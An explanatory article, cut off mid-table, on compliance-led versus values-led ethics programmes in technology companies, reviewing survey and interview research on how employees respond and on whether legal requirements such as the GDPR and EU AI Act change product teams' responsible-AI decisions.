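# Compliance-led and values-led ethics in technology companies: does calling it "regulation" change what teams do?

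## What compliance-led and values-led ethics are

Technology companies employ people to find and reduce the harms that their products may cause, such as a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men. For products that use artificial intelligence, the industry calls this work responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. A company can organise the work in two broad ways. Compliance-led ethics treats ethical practice as rules that staff must follow, enforced through monitoring and penalties. Values-led ethics treats it as shared commitments that staff apply using their own judgment. Most companies do some of both, and the balance affects what happens when an ethical concern conflicts with a launch date.

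Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed an applied scientist whom a company had brought in to reduce the harms of a product before a major launch. The company had well-developed ethics guidelines and formal release procedures, but the scientist had only three months and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." If the scientist found a fault whose repair would delay the launch, they could tell the product managers either that repairing it was right or that the law required it. Another interviewee thought the legal argument was far stronger, saying that once "a single lawyer" calls something a regulatory requirement, that "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." This is one person's estimate, and it isn't based on trying both arguments on the same fault.

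An ethics worker is an employee whose job is to find and reduce harms from the company's products, usually without authority over them. Job titles vary, and the work may be called responsible AI, AI ethics or trust and safety. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 ethics workers at eight companies between February and July 2023. All were in the United States, and most were engineers or product managers. Five did the work on contract or as volunteers. They measured harms, wrote guidance, audited products internally and did red teaming, which means attacking a product to find its faults. The product team, made up of the managers, engineers and designers who own the product, decided whether to ship it. One interviewee recalled an ethics team that had its own engineers, designers and managers but no product, so its members had to find products to work on. Ethics workers in that position get changes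 made by persuading others, so their choice of argument matters a lot to them.

### How the two approaches differ

| | Compliance-led ethics | Values-led ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | A legislator, regulator or court, or the company's own lawyers and compliance staff | Staff, their profession or the company's leaders |
| Who checks it | Auditors and compliance officers, and a regulator where a law applies | Colleagues, managers and the person doing the work |
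| What follows a breach | Discipline, a blocked release or a fine | Criticism and lost standing, often nothing formal |
| How much judgment staff use | Little: they ask whether a rule covers the case | A lot: they ask what the commitment demands in this case |

The top row is the least reliable guide to telling the two approaches apart. *Toward Strategically Managing for Organizational Integrity* (Fürst, 2025) attributes compliance standards mainly to outsiders such as legislatures, and integrity standards to the company itself. But it also counts obedience to a company's self-defined norms as compliance, which seems right. A company can write its own rule, audit it and punish people who break it, even if no law is involved. Its ethics is then compliance-led, because monitoring and penalties distinguish the approach, wherever the rule came from.

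The approaches also rest on different assumptions about employees. Killingsworth (2012), in *Modeling the Message*, described "command-and-control" programmes, which rely mainly on monitoring, detection and punishment. Their designers assume that employees weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the severity of the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Killingsworth, a corporate lawyer, thought that employees conclude from such a programme that management distrusts them and that a breach may be acceptable if the expected penalty is low enough. A values-based programme appeals instead to what employees already believe is right. Killingsworth regarded rules as "absolutely necessary" but wanted companies to stop relying on them alone.

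### Paine's contrast and the sentencing guidelines

The contrast goes back to Lynn Sharp Paine's 1994 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Managing for Organizational Integrity*. Fürst credits Paine as the first business ethics scholar to treat compliance and integrity as separate ideas. Under Paine's integrity strategy, managers take responsibility for ethical behaviour, define the company's guiding values and build them into daily operations, so that ethics stops being "a burdensome constraint". The strategy keeps a concern for the law, and Fürst likewise treats legal compliance as the minimum a company must meet before anyone can credit it with integrity. Treating compliance and values as rivals therefore leaves out part of Paine's position. In a later book chapter, Paine maintained that the distinction still holds but that too few people understand it.

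Paine wrote three years after US sentencing policy gave companies a financial reason to build compliance programmes. Under federal law, a company can be criminally liable for an employee's act even if the employee defied company policy. The US Sentencing Commission wanted to soften that rule for companies that had tried to prevent the crime. Its guidelines for organisations took effect on 1 November 1991. A court that applies them gives a convicted organisation a culpability score, which helps set the range of the fine. Four factors raise the score, including obstruction of justice and leaders' involvement in the crime. Two factors lower it. One is an effective compliance programme, and the other is self-reporting, cooperation or acceptance of responsibility.

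According to Law Journal Newsletters (2005), an effective programme takes three points off the score and as much as 25% off the fine. The Commission's own *An Overview of the United States Sentencing Commission* gives a much larger figure, "up to 95 percent" in some cases. The credit depends on the company reporting the offence promptly and on senior staff having had no part in it.

*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a thirty-year review for the Commission, reports that federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations between the fiscal years 1992 and 2021. Only eleven received the reduction for an effective programme. This is weak evidence about whether programmes work, because the count leaves out companies whose programmes prevented the crime. Courts also applied the fine guidelines to only 2,421 of the organisations, about 90% of offenders had no programme,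 and most had fewer than 50 employees. Grilli and colleagues, who work for the Commission, consider its main achievement to be the spread of its criteria to companies that no court has sentenced.

In 2004 the Commission added ethics to those criteria. Congress had ordered a review of the guidelines in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the commissioners had already begun to ask whether a good compliance programme implied ethics or should include it explicitly. On 1 November 2004 the criteria moved from the commentary into a separate guideline, "Effective Compliance and Ethics Program". It required companies to train people up to the top of the organisation and to promote a culture "that encourages ethical conduct" as well as obedience to the law. Two months later the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*, so judges may now depart from the fines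 the guidelines produce.

A company can now combine the two approaches by promoting ethical values to earn a lighter legal penalty. A judge can't easily tell whether its staff hold those values or only click through the annual training. Companies give much more attention to compliance than to ethics, according to *Compliance & Ethics Programs*, a research guide from Ethical Systems.

### Whose values

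In a technology company, "values" can mean a profession's code, the company's published principles or an employee's own conscience, and these can conflict.

A professional code sets out what members of an occupation expect of one another. Buwert (2017), in *Examining the Professional Codes of Design Organisations*, compared fourteen codes for designers. All fourteen include a duty of confidentiality, nine mention a general responsibility to society and to avoid harm, and six mention human rights and unfair discrimination. Buwert cautions that these counts do not measure how much designers care about each principle. But most of the codes give a designer nothing specific to cite in an argument with an employer about discrimination. A code that does cover it helps, because refusing a demand is easier as a member of a profession than as a lone individual. Eight of the codes also bind members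 to accept disciplinary action, so a professional code can work as a set of enforceable rules. Membership is voluntary, however, and a product team may include no members.

Company principles are public statements in which a firm commits itself to values such as fairness or transparency. The employer writes them and can change them. Ahlawat and colleagues note that such principles seldom come with concrete commitments or a means of enforcement, and some critics dismiss them as ethics washing, the use of ethical language to look responsible without changing conduct.

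Because personal conscience doesn't depend on written rules, its effects vary from team to team. At the companies Ahlawat and colleagues studied, where no regulation or company policy set specific objectives, the product teams that agreed to work with ethics workers were often those whose members cared about ethics or fairness and had time to spare. Users of other teams' products didn't get this attention, even if the company had published ethical principles.

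### The GDPR and the EU AI Act

Two European laws come up most often when product teams talk about regulation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data. A product team needs a lawful ground before it collects or uses such data, and the law offers six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- the protection of someone's life
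- a public task
- the company's "legitimate interests"

Ahlawat and colleagues, drawing on the privacy scholar Ari Waldman, note that the GDPR gives very little guidance on what counts as a legitimate interest, so a company's own professionals have wide room to define it. The GDPR also requires teams to assess the risks in advance when a use of data is likely to endanger people's rights. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

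The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some outright. According to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, these include systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The Act places the heaviest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" systems, such as software that examines visa applications. Before selling one, a developer must assess and reduce its risks, use data good enough to minimise discriminatory results, log the system's activity, document how it works and provide for human oversight. The European Commission says these obligations, which were postponed, will apply from 2 December 2027.

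The GDPR and the EU AI Act can conflict. A team that wants to know whether its product treats ethnic groups differently needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. Ethics workers in the American study often lacked demographic data too, and some used language, region or zip code as proxies. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments that postponed the high-risk duties also widened the legal basis for certain uses of personal data to detect bias.

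### The word, the legal force and the programme

According to the US Sentencing Commission's overview, a company may call its programme "compliance", "ethics" or anything else, provided that the programme meets the requirements. A judge can therefore ignore the label. It is harder to establish whether product teams ignore it, because "regulation" can change three things at once.

Legal framing means presenting ethics work to colleagues as something the law requires or soon will. Legal force means an actual duty backed by a regulator, court or penalty, whatever people call the work. The programme is how the company runs its ethics work: who reviews a product, whether the reviewer can stop a launch, and what happens to a team that skips the review.

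Any of these can change without the others. The scientist with three months could use legal framing today by citing the AI Act's high-risk duties, a year before they bind anyone. A manager could ask an engineer for a consent screen that the GDPR requires but describe it only as a better sign-up page, so the engineer never hears of the legal duty. A company can also run a strict programme that no law requires. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed described a responsible AI review that was optional at first and that the company later made compulsory. It had become "just another thing that teams have to go through", alongside the reviews for privacy, accessibility and security.

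When a law takes effect, lawyers start to cite it, a regulator gains the power to punish, and the company hires reviewers and writes forms, often within the same few months. An employee who says that the law changed the product may be right but unable to tell which of these changes did it. Much of the evidence consists of such accounts. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products, of which 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn how a decision came about, but an interviewer cannot hold the law fixed while changing what a manager calls it.

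*Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs* (Weaver and Treviño, 1999) surveyed employees of a single financial services company about whether they saw its ethics programme as a matter of compliance or of values. They all worked under much the same law and the same official programme, so differences in their answers cannot come from differences in legal force. The differences may still come from the employees themselves, since someone who already distrusts management is more likely to see a programme as a system of punishment.

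Comparisons of regulated and unregulated problems are also hard to interpret, because legislators tend to act on harms that the public already recognises, such as discrimination in hiring or the misuse of personal data. A product team may fix these problems more readily because a law exists, or because everyone on the team already agreed that they were problems.

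## How employees respond to the two kinds of ethics programme

Most of the numbers on how staff respond to ethics programmes come from surveys of large American companies in general, and the best-known surveys date from 1999. Employees reported what they thought their company's programme was for and how they and their colleagues behaved. The researchers then looked at which answers were correlated.

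### Two surveys from 1999

Weaver and Treviño, in *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs*, scored separately how far employees saw the financial services company's programme as values-led and as compliance-led, so an employee could see it as both. A stronger sense of values was associated with seven outcomes, and a stronger sense of compliance with four of the seven. When each score was adjusted for the other, the values score generally explained more of the differences between employees.

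Weaver (2014), in *Encouraging Ethics in Organizations*, later listed what employees report when they see a programme as strongly values-led:

- less unethical behaviour around them
- more awareness of ethical issues at work
- a stronger sense that they can bring management bad news
- more willingness to report ethical problems to management
- more requests for ethical advice
- stronger commitment to the company
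- a greater sense of personal integrity
- better decisions, in their own opinion

This makes eight outcomes, which Weaver attributes to employees of several large organisations. The list probably merges the financial company's results with those of a second survey, which covered six companies.

The two scores also interacted in predicting whether employees would report misconduct, meaning that the effect of each score depended on the level of the other. Weaver's explanation is that a supportive, values-led setting makes the compliance parts of a programme work better. For example, employees who believe that management cares about ethics would see calling an anonymous hotline as a way to help, while those who don't might see it as informing on a colleague for the legal department.

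According to Weaver, a values-led programme depends on employees adopting the company's values as their own. One company that Weaver and Treviño described chose broad ideals such as respect and responsibility, and expected leaders in many departments to model them instead of leaving the job to lawyers or human resources. It also closed its separate executive dining rooms, which fitted the message about respect. Weaver adds that such a company sometimes still has to discipline or dismiss people who flagrantly violate its values.

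In the second survey, *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance*, Treviño and colleagues (1999) asked employees of six large American companies what worked and what hurt in ethics programmes. *How Your Ethics Programs Are Perceived* (1999), a short notice in the trade publication Workforce, reports a sample of more than 2,800 people and credits the survey to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. A values-based approach again had the best results. Weaver and Treviño worked on both surveys, so the second confirms the first less strongly than a matching result from a separate team would have.

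According to Killingsworth, nine features of a company's culture together had a larger effect than the choice between compliance and values in the six-company survey. Each was associated with better results on all seven outcomes. They included leaders' commitment to ethics, fair treatment of employees and open discussion of ethical issues. Treviño and colleagues report that the two most harmful factors were employees' belief that the programme existed only to protect top management from blame, and a culture of unquestioning obedience and self-interest.

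The Workforce notice goes further and warns that a programme seen as protection for top management can lead to more unethical conduct than having no programme. That comparison is shaky because all six companies surveyed had programmes. The weaker claim, that seeing a programme this way does serious damage, has better support. Employees can also easily come to see it this way. Since a programme can reduce the company's fine, an employee who signs a code of conduct every year may suspect that the signature is there to show who broke the rules. Someone who thinks this has little reason to use the hotline.

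Senior managers are badly placed to notice employees' distrust of an ethics programme. Treviño, Weaver and Michael Brown surveyed three large corporations for a 2008 paper, summarised in the Journal of Accountancy's *Highlights of Finance and Accounting Ethics Research* (2010). Senior managers were less likely than production and clerical workers to think the ethics programme existed to protect the people at the top, and more confident that employees would report unethical behaviour.

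### Why employees follow rules

In *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?*, Tyler and Blader (2005) used two studies of employees to compare two explanations of rule-following, command-and-control and self-regulation. Under self-regulation, people obey because they want to, which depends on their judging that management is entitled to set the rules and that the company's values agree with their own. According to the Institute for PR's *Employee Rule Adherence*, the studies measured both rule-breaking and adherence to company policy. Self-regulation had the stronger influence in both studies.

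Killingsworth attributes more than 80% of employees' "compliance choices" to these internal motives and less than 20% to fear of punishment or hope of reward. A survey can't count choices in that way. Such percentages normally describe how much of the difference between employees each set of factors explains in a statistical model, so they don't mean that a company could drop its penalties and keep 80% of the compliance. Killingsworth also says that 3% or 4% of any large group act largely without a conscience and can be governed only by monitoring and punishment.

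Employees judge management's right to set rules mostly by whether its procedures are fair, including whether they get a hearing, whether managers explain decisions and whether the same rules apply at every rank. In Tyler's research, fair procedures influenced rule-following more than fair or favourable outcomes did. Treviño made a similar point in The Christian Science Monitor's *Workers to Firms* after a study of four large companies: "When you say 'ethics' to employees, they think fairness."

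In work by Treviño and Weaver that Killingsworth cites, perceived fairness correlated strongly with misconduct (-0.49) and with willingness to report it internally (0.71). Correlations run from -1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Fairness therefore shared about half its variation with willingness to report and about a quarter with misconduct. A company may then weaken its ethics programme by making an unfair promotion or excusing a star performer, even if it leaves the programme itself unchanged.

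Killingsworth also gives an example of legal framing. At a client with 80,000 employees, a human resources executive emailed staff that the company would run sexual harassment training in California because state law required it. Within minutes the chief executive replied to everyone that the company would do it "because it's the right thing to do", and would do it nationwide, though no law required it for employees outside California. But the reply changed the policy as well as the reason for it, and Killingsworth does not measure whether managers behaved better afterwards.

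### What happens where no rule applies

Rule-following is a narrow test of an ethics programme because some harms break no rule. Stansbury and Barry (2007) argue in *Ethics Programs and the Paradox of Control* that a programme can make employees more obedient but worse at handling such cases.

Stansbury and Barry start from the idea that every ethics programme is a system of control, meant to align employees' behaviour with management's values. Where management dictates and enforces the standard, employees learn to pass doubtful cases to legal or human resources experts. They get little practice in judging such cases themselves, and their ability and motivation to do so may decline. Stansbury and Barry call this an "atrophy of moral competence". The effect should show most in new situations that no rule covers yet, which product teams often meet when they build new kinds of technology.

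Stansbury and Barry argue from psychology and organisation theory, and did not measure employees' judgment before and after a strict programme. Their argument is also a weaker case against compliance than it first appears. According to the Journal of Accountancy's summary, they advise companies to keep accountability for specific violations and add coaching and goal-setting. They also recommend telling employees which principles take precedence, for example whether customer safety outranks animal rights. Employees can then apply the ranking to cases its writers never considered.

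The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Ethics & Compliance Training* (2017) found that learning to solve ethical dilemmas seemed to be the most effective single training activity, and that live sessions in person had far better results than other formats. Employees described their training as being about compliance, regulation and standards, although the people in charge of it had stated different aims. A company may therefore believe it runs a values-led programme while its staff experience a compliance-led one, and the 1999 surveys suggest that the employees' view is what matters.

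### When formal rules help

Other surveys offer more support for rules. *Ethical Codes of Conduct and Organizational Context* (2001), a study of 613 American management accountants, found that those in companies with a code of ethics perceived less wrongdoing at work but were no more willing to report it. The codes of their profession affected neither perceived wrongdoing nor willingness to report it, which suggests that professional codes are a poor substitute for company rules. Borry and colleagues (2018), in *Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following*, found that people follow rules more when the rules are formal and consistent. Consistency is also part of what employees mean by fair procedure, so this result fits with Tyler and Blader's.

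Researchers disagree more sharply about where formal systems do the most good. Weaver holds that a code has little influence by itself and is more likely to help in a company whose climate is already highly ethical. Ethical Systems' *The Ethics "Fix"* describes a 2014 study by Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues of 974 employees of for-profit organisations, which suggests the opposite. Formal measures such as ethics training and advice hotlines predicted less deception only where employees felt strong informal pressure to break ethical standards.

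Both could be right, because the studies measured different things. If a company's staff seldom deceive anyone, a hotline has little deception to prevent. But an employee who sees something wrong must trust management before speaking up, and an ethical climate builds that trust. On this reading, a company with a bad culture needs its rules to restrain people, while one with a good culture gets more use from its reporting channels. No single study here tests both parts of this explanation.

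### Ethical companies may choose values-led programmes

Nearly all these findings come from one-time surveys. If employees who see a values-led programme also see less misconduct, the programme may have reduced it, or the company may already have been honest and its managers may have chosen a values-led programme because it suited them.

*Corporate Ethics Programs as Control Systems* (Weaver, Treviño and Philip Cochran, 1999) provides direct evidence for this second possibility. It found that pressure from outside the company had more influence on a programme's scope, while management's commitment to ethics had more influence on whether the programme leaned towards compliance or values. Since the six-company survey found that leaders' commitment also improves conduct, that commitment could produce both the values-led programme and the good behaviour.

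In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *State of Ethics in Large Companies*, 87% of employees who saw violations at companies with effective programmes reported them, against 32% where programmes were lacking. The organisation's chief executive concluded that companies which invest in ethics "reap an enormous return". The gap is large enough that programmes may well explain some of it, but companies that invest heavily in ethics probably also differ from others in their managers, hiring and treatment of whistleblowers, which could also affect reporting.

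Weaver and Treviño studied a single company, which removes differences between companies but not between departments. An employee with a fair and honest supervisor may think well of the ethics programme and also see little misconduct, even if the programme has no effect on either.

Cause and effect can also run the other way. Killingsworth cites the 2007 National Business Ethics Survey of more than 3,450 employed adults, which covered six signs of a bad working environment, such as a lack of trust that managers keep their promises. At companies with none of the six signs, 37% of employees had seen misconduct in the past year, compared with 74% at companies with two and 88% at companies with three. Distrust may well encourage misconduct, but seeing a manager cheat also gives employees good reason to stop trusting managers.

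Another weakness is that the same person usually supplies both measures, so general resentment of the company could explain part of a correlation as high as 0.71.

### Studies that follow employees over time

Measuring people before and after a change deals with some of these problems. Warren, Gaspar and Laufer (2014), in *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?*, surveyed employees of a bank before and after it introduced formal ethics training, the sort of measure that critics of the sentencing guidelines dismiss as cosmetic. Two years after a single session, they found positive effects on the bank's ethical culture. The bank's earlier character cannot explain the change, but other events there during those two years might.

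The largest study examines conduct instead of opinions. Zachary Kowaleski, Andrew Sutherland and Felix Vetter followed nearly 1.2 million investment advisers and financial representatives in the United States over ten years, according to Wealth Professional's *A study from the University of Notre Dame has examined whether ethics training works*. In 2010 the qualifying exam for investment advisers cut its share of questions on rules and ethics from 80% to 50% and added technical questions in their place. The version advisers took depended on when they sat the exam, not on its ethics content, so the study avoids much of the selection problem in the surveys.

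Advisers who had passed the older version of the exam, which covered more rules and ethics, were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than colleagues at the same employer, in the same place and year. Roddel (2019), in *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, calls this the first large-sample study of how such training affects behaviour and employment decisions in finance. The exam tested rules and ethics together, so it is hard to tell whether the effect came from knowing the rules or from a change in values. Kowaleski and colleagues think both knowledge and values changed, partly because advisers who had sat the older exam were more likely to leave employers involved in scandals. If so, an exam that these advisers had to pass to get a licence affected what they were willing to be part of.

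## How a legal requirement changes a product decision

Training and fair management affect employees individually, but several people with different targets decide whether to launch a product, and an ethics worker who objects usually has no vote. The most detailed account of how a legal requirement affects that decision comes from Ahlawat and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people for 30 to 60 minutes each about their daily work and its effect on products.

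### Without a law, the product team decides

The interviewees had far more control over finding and measuring faults than over fixing them. Measuring a fault has little effect on the product team, while fixing it can delay a launch or remove a feature. One interviewee's team had added a fairness metric to the company's platform for testing product changes so that engineers would see the result. The interviewee said that getting the metric included was one thing, but "having people take action on it is another."

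The ethics team for a generative AI product wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people could misuse them. The product team saw the ability to handle them as a selling point and refused to limit it. It eventually kept that function but accepted the ethics team's stricter recommendations for other parts of the system. The applied scientist who described the dispute was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but thought product managers should make the final call. "Ultimately this is the right way for it to be done," the scientist said, because a model also has to be useful and cheap enough to run.

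### From a legal duty to a launch date

A legal requirement starts to affect a product when the company's lawyers or policy staff decide that a law applies to it. Thirteen of the 26 interviewees described taking guidance from these colleagues and ranking their work by regulatory risk. Some companies had formal release procedures, with several checkpoints and specific people to approve each stage, and used them mainly for products that legal and policy staff had marked as high-risk. Lawyers therefore influence which faults anyone looks for well before any argument about a launch date.

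For a legal requirement to change a product decision, the lawyer has to be fairly sure that it applies. If the lawyer can say only that it may apply, the product manager has room to argue. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed fifteen people in Ireland and the UK whose companies used AI in their core business. Five of them were confused about what the EU AI Act would mean in practice.

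The duty then turns an uncertain harm into a cost that a manager can compare with other costs. Product teams plan around revenue and features, usually two weeks to three months ahead. Ethics workers could often point only to risks that might never happen and were hard to put a number on. One interviewee contrasted this with a colleague who can promise that a feature will "contribute 20% to our main goal metric by the end of Q3." Once a law applies, the risk comes with a named regulator and often a published maximum fine. Seven interviewees said they had told product teams that ethics work could help the company avoid expensive lawsuits. Ahlawat and colleagues think that damage to the company's reputation probably mattered more than the money.

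The threat of fines is greater for small companies. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) reports interviews with people who manage data for machine learning, most of whom attributed their care with data to audits, legal obligations and fear of fines. One, at a small company, said of the GDPR that "if we get big fines, we are likely to be bankrupt." The GDPR caps fines at €20 million or 4% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 million could in principle be fined twice its annual turnover, while one with a turnover above €500 million risks at most 4%. The researchers chose interviewees with some experience of compliance, so fear of fines is probably less common among data workers in general.

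Seven of the fifteen people McCormack and colleagues interviewed thought fines, or orders to stop an activity, were at least somewhat helpful in policing companies. Five of those seven also worried that fines were too low or not effective enough.

Once a lawyer says a fix is legally required, the product manager no longer has the final say. The interviewee who said that a single lawyer could override the executives advised ethics workers to "use legal as the arbitrator." Until a lawyer steps in, the ethics worker has to persuade the product manager that a harm justifies a delay. To ship without the fix after that, the product manager has to persuade the lawyer that the duty doesn't apply or find an executive willing to go against legal advice.

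Sympathetic executives can also override a product manager without any law, and four interviewees described leaders who had backed them in this way. But that support depends on particular people staying in their jobs, while a legal duty remains after they leave. One interviewee said that an ethics team's work could be "wiped out overnight," and several of the 26 interviewees lost their jobs in layoffs before or after the interviews.

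Once the law requires a practice, staff and deadlines usually follow. Some interviewees said their companies had whole teams that documented AI models to comply with legislation, or worked to make ad delivery fairer. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, legal liability can turn "nice to have" practices into "must haves", as when Facebook agreed in 2022 to drop a tool that had enabled discriminatory advertising. Ethics teams with a formal review process also separated the fixes a product needed before release from those that could wait, and a fix required by law belongs in the first group.

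Legal requirements don't always bring extra staff. Deng and colleagues' review describes research in finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Companies there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely supported it or assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports a survey of fifteen people about the EU AI Act. They rated the Act as highly important, yet seven of them spent less than ten hours a month working out and checking their regulatory obligations, including those under the GDPR. The survey is very small, and the delay to the Act's high-risk duties gives companies a reason to wait.

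### Product quality and crises

Ethics workers had two other arguments that persuaded product teams. One was that an ethical fault is a defect in the product. A language model that invents facts or produces abusive text is harder to sell, so the product team already has a reason to fix it. A product manager on an ethics team at a social media company gave the hypothetical example of racial bias in how the platform lets creators earn money, which would be a "big trustbuster for the customer experience." Five interviewees described making this kind of business case to win support. Eight others sincerely equated ethical AI with a product that works accurately and consistently for each user.

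Teams can make this argument without a lawyer, but it is weaker when fewer users are affected. One engineer wanted to promote better local community content to encourage civic engagement, and the team that owned the product resisted because such a "little sliver of content" would not help it reach its main goals. Anti-discrimination law, by contrast, protects members of small groups as well as large ones.

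The legal and product-quality arguments can support each other. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop where a company's staff worked through legal requirements for their AI product. One participant stopped thinking of governance as a "necessary evil" and began to see "an overlap with improving product quality." But participants still thought verification requirements did nothing for the product, and the workshop didn't settle who would give up time to do the work. A company can get some cooperation by explaining what a rule is for, but a rule with no visible benefit to the product still depends on enforcement.

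The other argument ethics workers could use was a crisis. When a fault had become a scandal, or was plainly hurting many people, they temporarily had more control over the product than usual and could "be more heavy-handed in how we fix the model," as one put it. Product teams were also more cooperative during elections and public unrest. Some of the changes lasted. One engineer had developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during such periods, which led to a broader project on the subject.

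A crisis, however, comes after the harm has started, and it favours quick repairs. One interviewee, discussing a product team's emergency response to bad publicity, expected teams that left out responsible AI staff to choose "band-aid solutions" nine times out of ten. A legal duty can apply before anyone is hurt and still apply after press coverage ends.

Ahlawat and colleagues judged regulatory readiness the most effective way to change what product teams do. They based this on the interviews as a whole. A count of interviewees would not have led to the same judgment, because the paper cites thirteen people for ranking their work by regulatory risk, thirteen for treating ethics as product quality and nine for the extra authority that a crisis brings. But the legal argument narrowed the range of problems that ethics workers could pursue.

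### What ethics workers can see

All these accounts come from people who see only part of the decision. Ahlawat and colleagues chose not to seek out lawyers or policy staff, and the product managers in their sample worked on ethics. Interviewees often admitted knowing little about how product teams reached their final decisions. The paper cites twelve people on this point, including the one who described the power of a single lawyer. That interviewee was a volunteer who had informally taken over some ethics work after the company laid off a senior ethics employee. Such a person may well have seen lawyers win arguments without knowing why the executives gave way. For example, an executive might already have doubted the launch and welcomed a legal reason to delay it.

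The interviews also don't show whether teams responded to the legal framing or to the law itself. The laws that interviewees invoked, especially on privacy and civil rights, were mostly in force or on the way. The paper reports no case in which an ethics worker called a repair a legal requirement with no law behind it, or won a legally required repair without mentioning the law. The lawyer's role suggests that legal framing alone would often fail, because a product manager who doubts the claim can ask the legal department. It could still work on a team that never asks. Ahlawat and colleagues call for research that can establish causes, particularly on whether regulation works.

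### Regulation as a lever for investment

Deng and colleagues covered research published up to August 2025, so their review shows whether the American interviews fit a wider pattern. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. Across the literature, practitioners suggested four ways to get more support:

- make the work easier to do
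- point to long-term profit and reputation
- show that customers want it
- cite existing or expected regulation

Deng and colleagues call regulation "a powerful lever for securing organizational investment". Practitioners used it to present responsible AI as a condition of doing business in a regulated market, which gives the whole company a reason to fund it regardless of any one team's ethical commitments. The review cites six of its 161 studies for this finding, though many of the others addressed different questions, such as how engineers use fairness software.

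One of the six, Orr and Davis's *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (2020), draws on interviews with 21 practitioners in Australia. They saw themselves as mediators, with powerful bodies setting the terms of production on one side, and users and AI systems changing in ways the practitioners could not control on the other. As a result, Orr and Davis found, responsibility for an AI system's social effects was spread so widely that it was hard to hold anyone to account. This may help to explain why the legal argument works. People who believe that others set the limits of their work can easily accept a legal limit, whereas acting on their own values would mean taking on a responsibility that they think lies elsewhere.

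*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly suggests that legal pressure could do a lot to get companies to involve the people an AI system affects. It bases this partly on an earlier report, which found that practitioners put the principles linked to compliance ahead of other responsible AI work.

Deng and colleagues, citing two studies, say that legal requirements are an especially effective lever in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Such a company already employs people who read new laws, and its executives are used to paying for their advice. It probably also has a review at which a lawyer can delay a release, so it can add a new duty to its existing checks. A company without these has to notice the law, work out what it means and create a procedure while trying to ship a product. Deng and colleagues also report that start-ups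 find it harder than large companies to secure support for responsible AI.

A legal department isn't enough if it works in isolation. Ten of the fifteen people McCormack and colleagues interviewed described poor communication between departments, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Compliance teams were often disconnected from the rest of the company.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that companies build large legal departments where the law is strict. In *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, people in banking and finance knew the regulations better than people in less regulated industries did. A bank's product team may follow legal advice because the bank's lawyers are powerful or because financial regulators are, and it is hard to tell which from the interview studies.

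### Awareness in Europe and the priority of privacy

Deng and colleagues also found that practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI. Awareness here means recognising that the issues exist and matter to the organisation, which is different from knowing how to deal with them or giving them priority. People in countries such as Germany, the Netherlands and Finland often traced their familiarity, particularly with privacy and security, to the GDPR. Practitioners in the United States and the UK more often first learned of responsible AI from company policies or public debate.

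These places differ in more than their laws. German practitioners also mentioned their country's tradition of worker councils, and Norwegian practitioners mentioned their country's tradition of involving users in design. In Australia, awareness came partly from the government's AI Ethics Principles, so a government can draw attention to the subject without passing a law.

A larger survey, *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025), also found a link between knowing the law and knowing the ethics. It covered 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, just after the EU AI Act entered into force. Familiarity with government initiatives on AI, particularly the Act, was the strongest predictor of familiarity with ethical principles. The Act may have taught people the principles, but people who already care about AI ethics are also more likely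 to read about a new AI law.

Privacy is a further test because it had the best-known law. It came first in all four surveys in the review that compared practitioners' priorities. The surveys disagreed about most of the other priorities. Two placed fairness and transparency fairly high, and two placed them lower. Deng and colleagues connect the agreement on privacy to the influence of privacy regulation.

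This is plausible, but one of the four surveys also questioned a representative sample of the American public, who gave privacy even more weight than the practitioners did, although most of them have no duties under privacy law. Public concern may therefore have led to both the legislation and the practitioners' ranking. *AI Ethics* (2022), a survey of 99 practitioners and lawmakers in twenty countries, found that respondents considered transparency and accountability as critical as privacy, and listed the absence of legal frameworks among the most common obstacles. Their regard for transparency and accountability probably didn't come mainly from the law.

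### Start-ups that had dealt with the GDPR

*Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) comes closest to measuring the effect on products. It surveyed AI start-ups between January and March 2021, asking whether each had ethical AI principles and whether those principles had ever had negative consequences for the firm. The survey received 225 responses, a 6% response rate, and the main analysis covers 160 firms. Of these, 58% had principles, 23% had turned down business because of them, 21% had stopped using some training data and 7% had dismissed an employee.

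Bessen and colleagues then compared start-ups with and without GDPR experience. They made the same comparison for start-ups that worked with other technology firms to get data. The table gives the differences in percentage points, adjusted for company size, location and the kinds of firm that tended to respond.

| What the start-up had done | GDPR experience | Data from a technology firm |
|---|---|---|
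| Adopted ethical AI principles | +24 | +23 |
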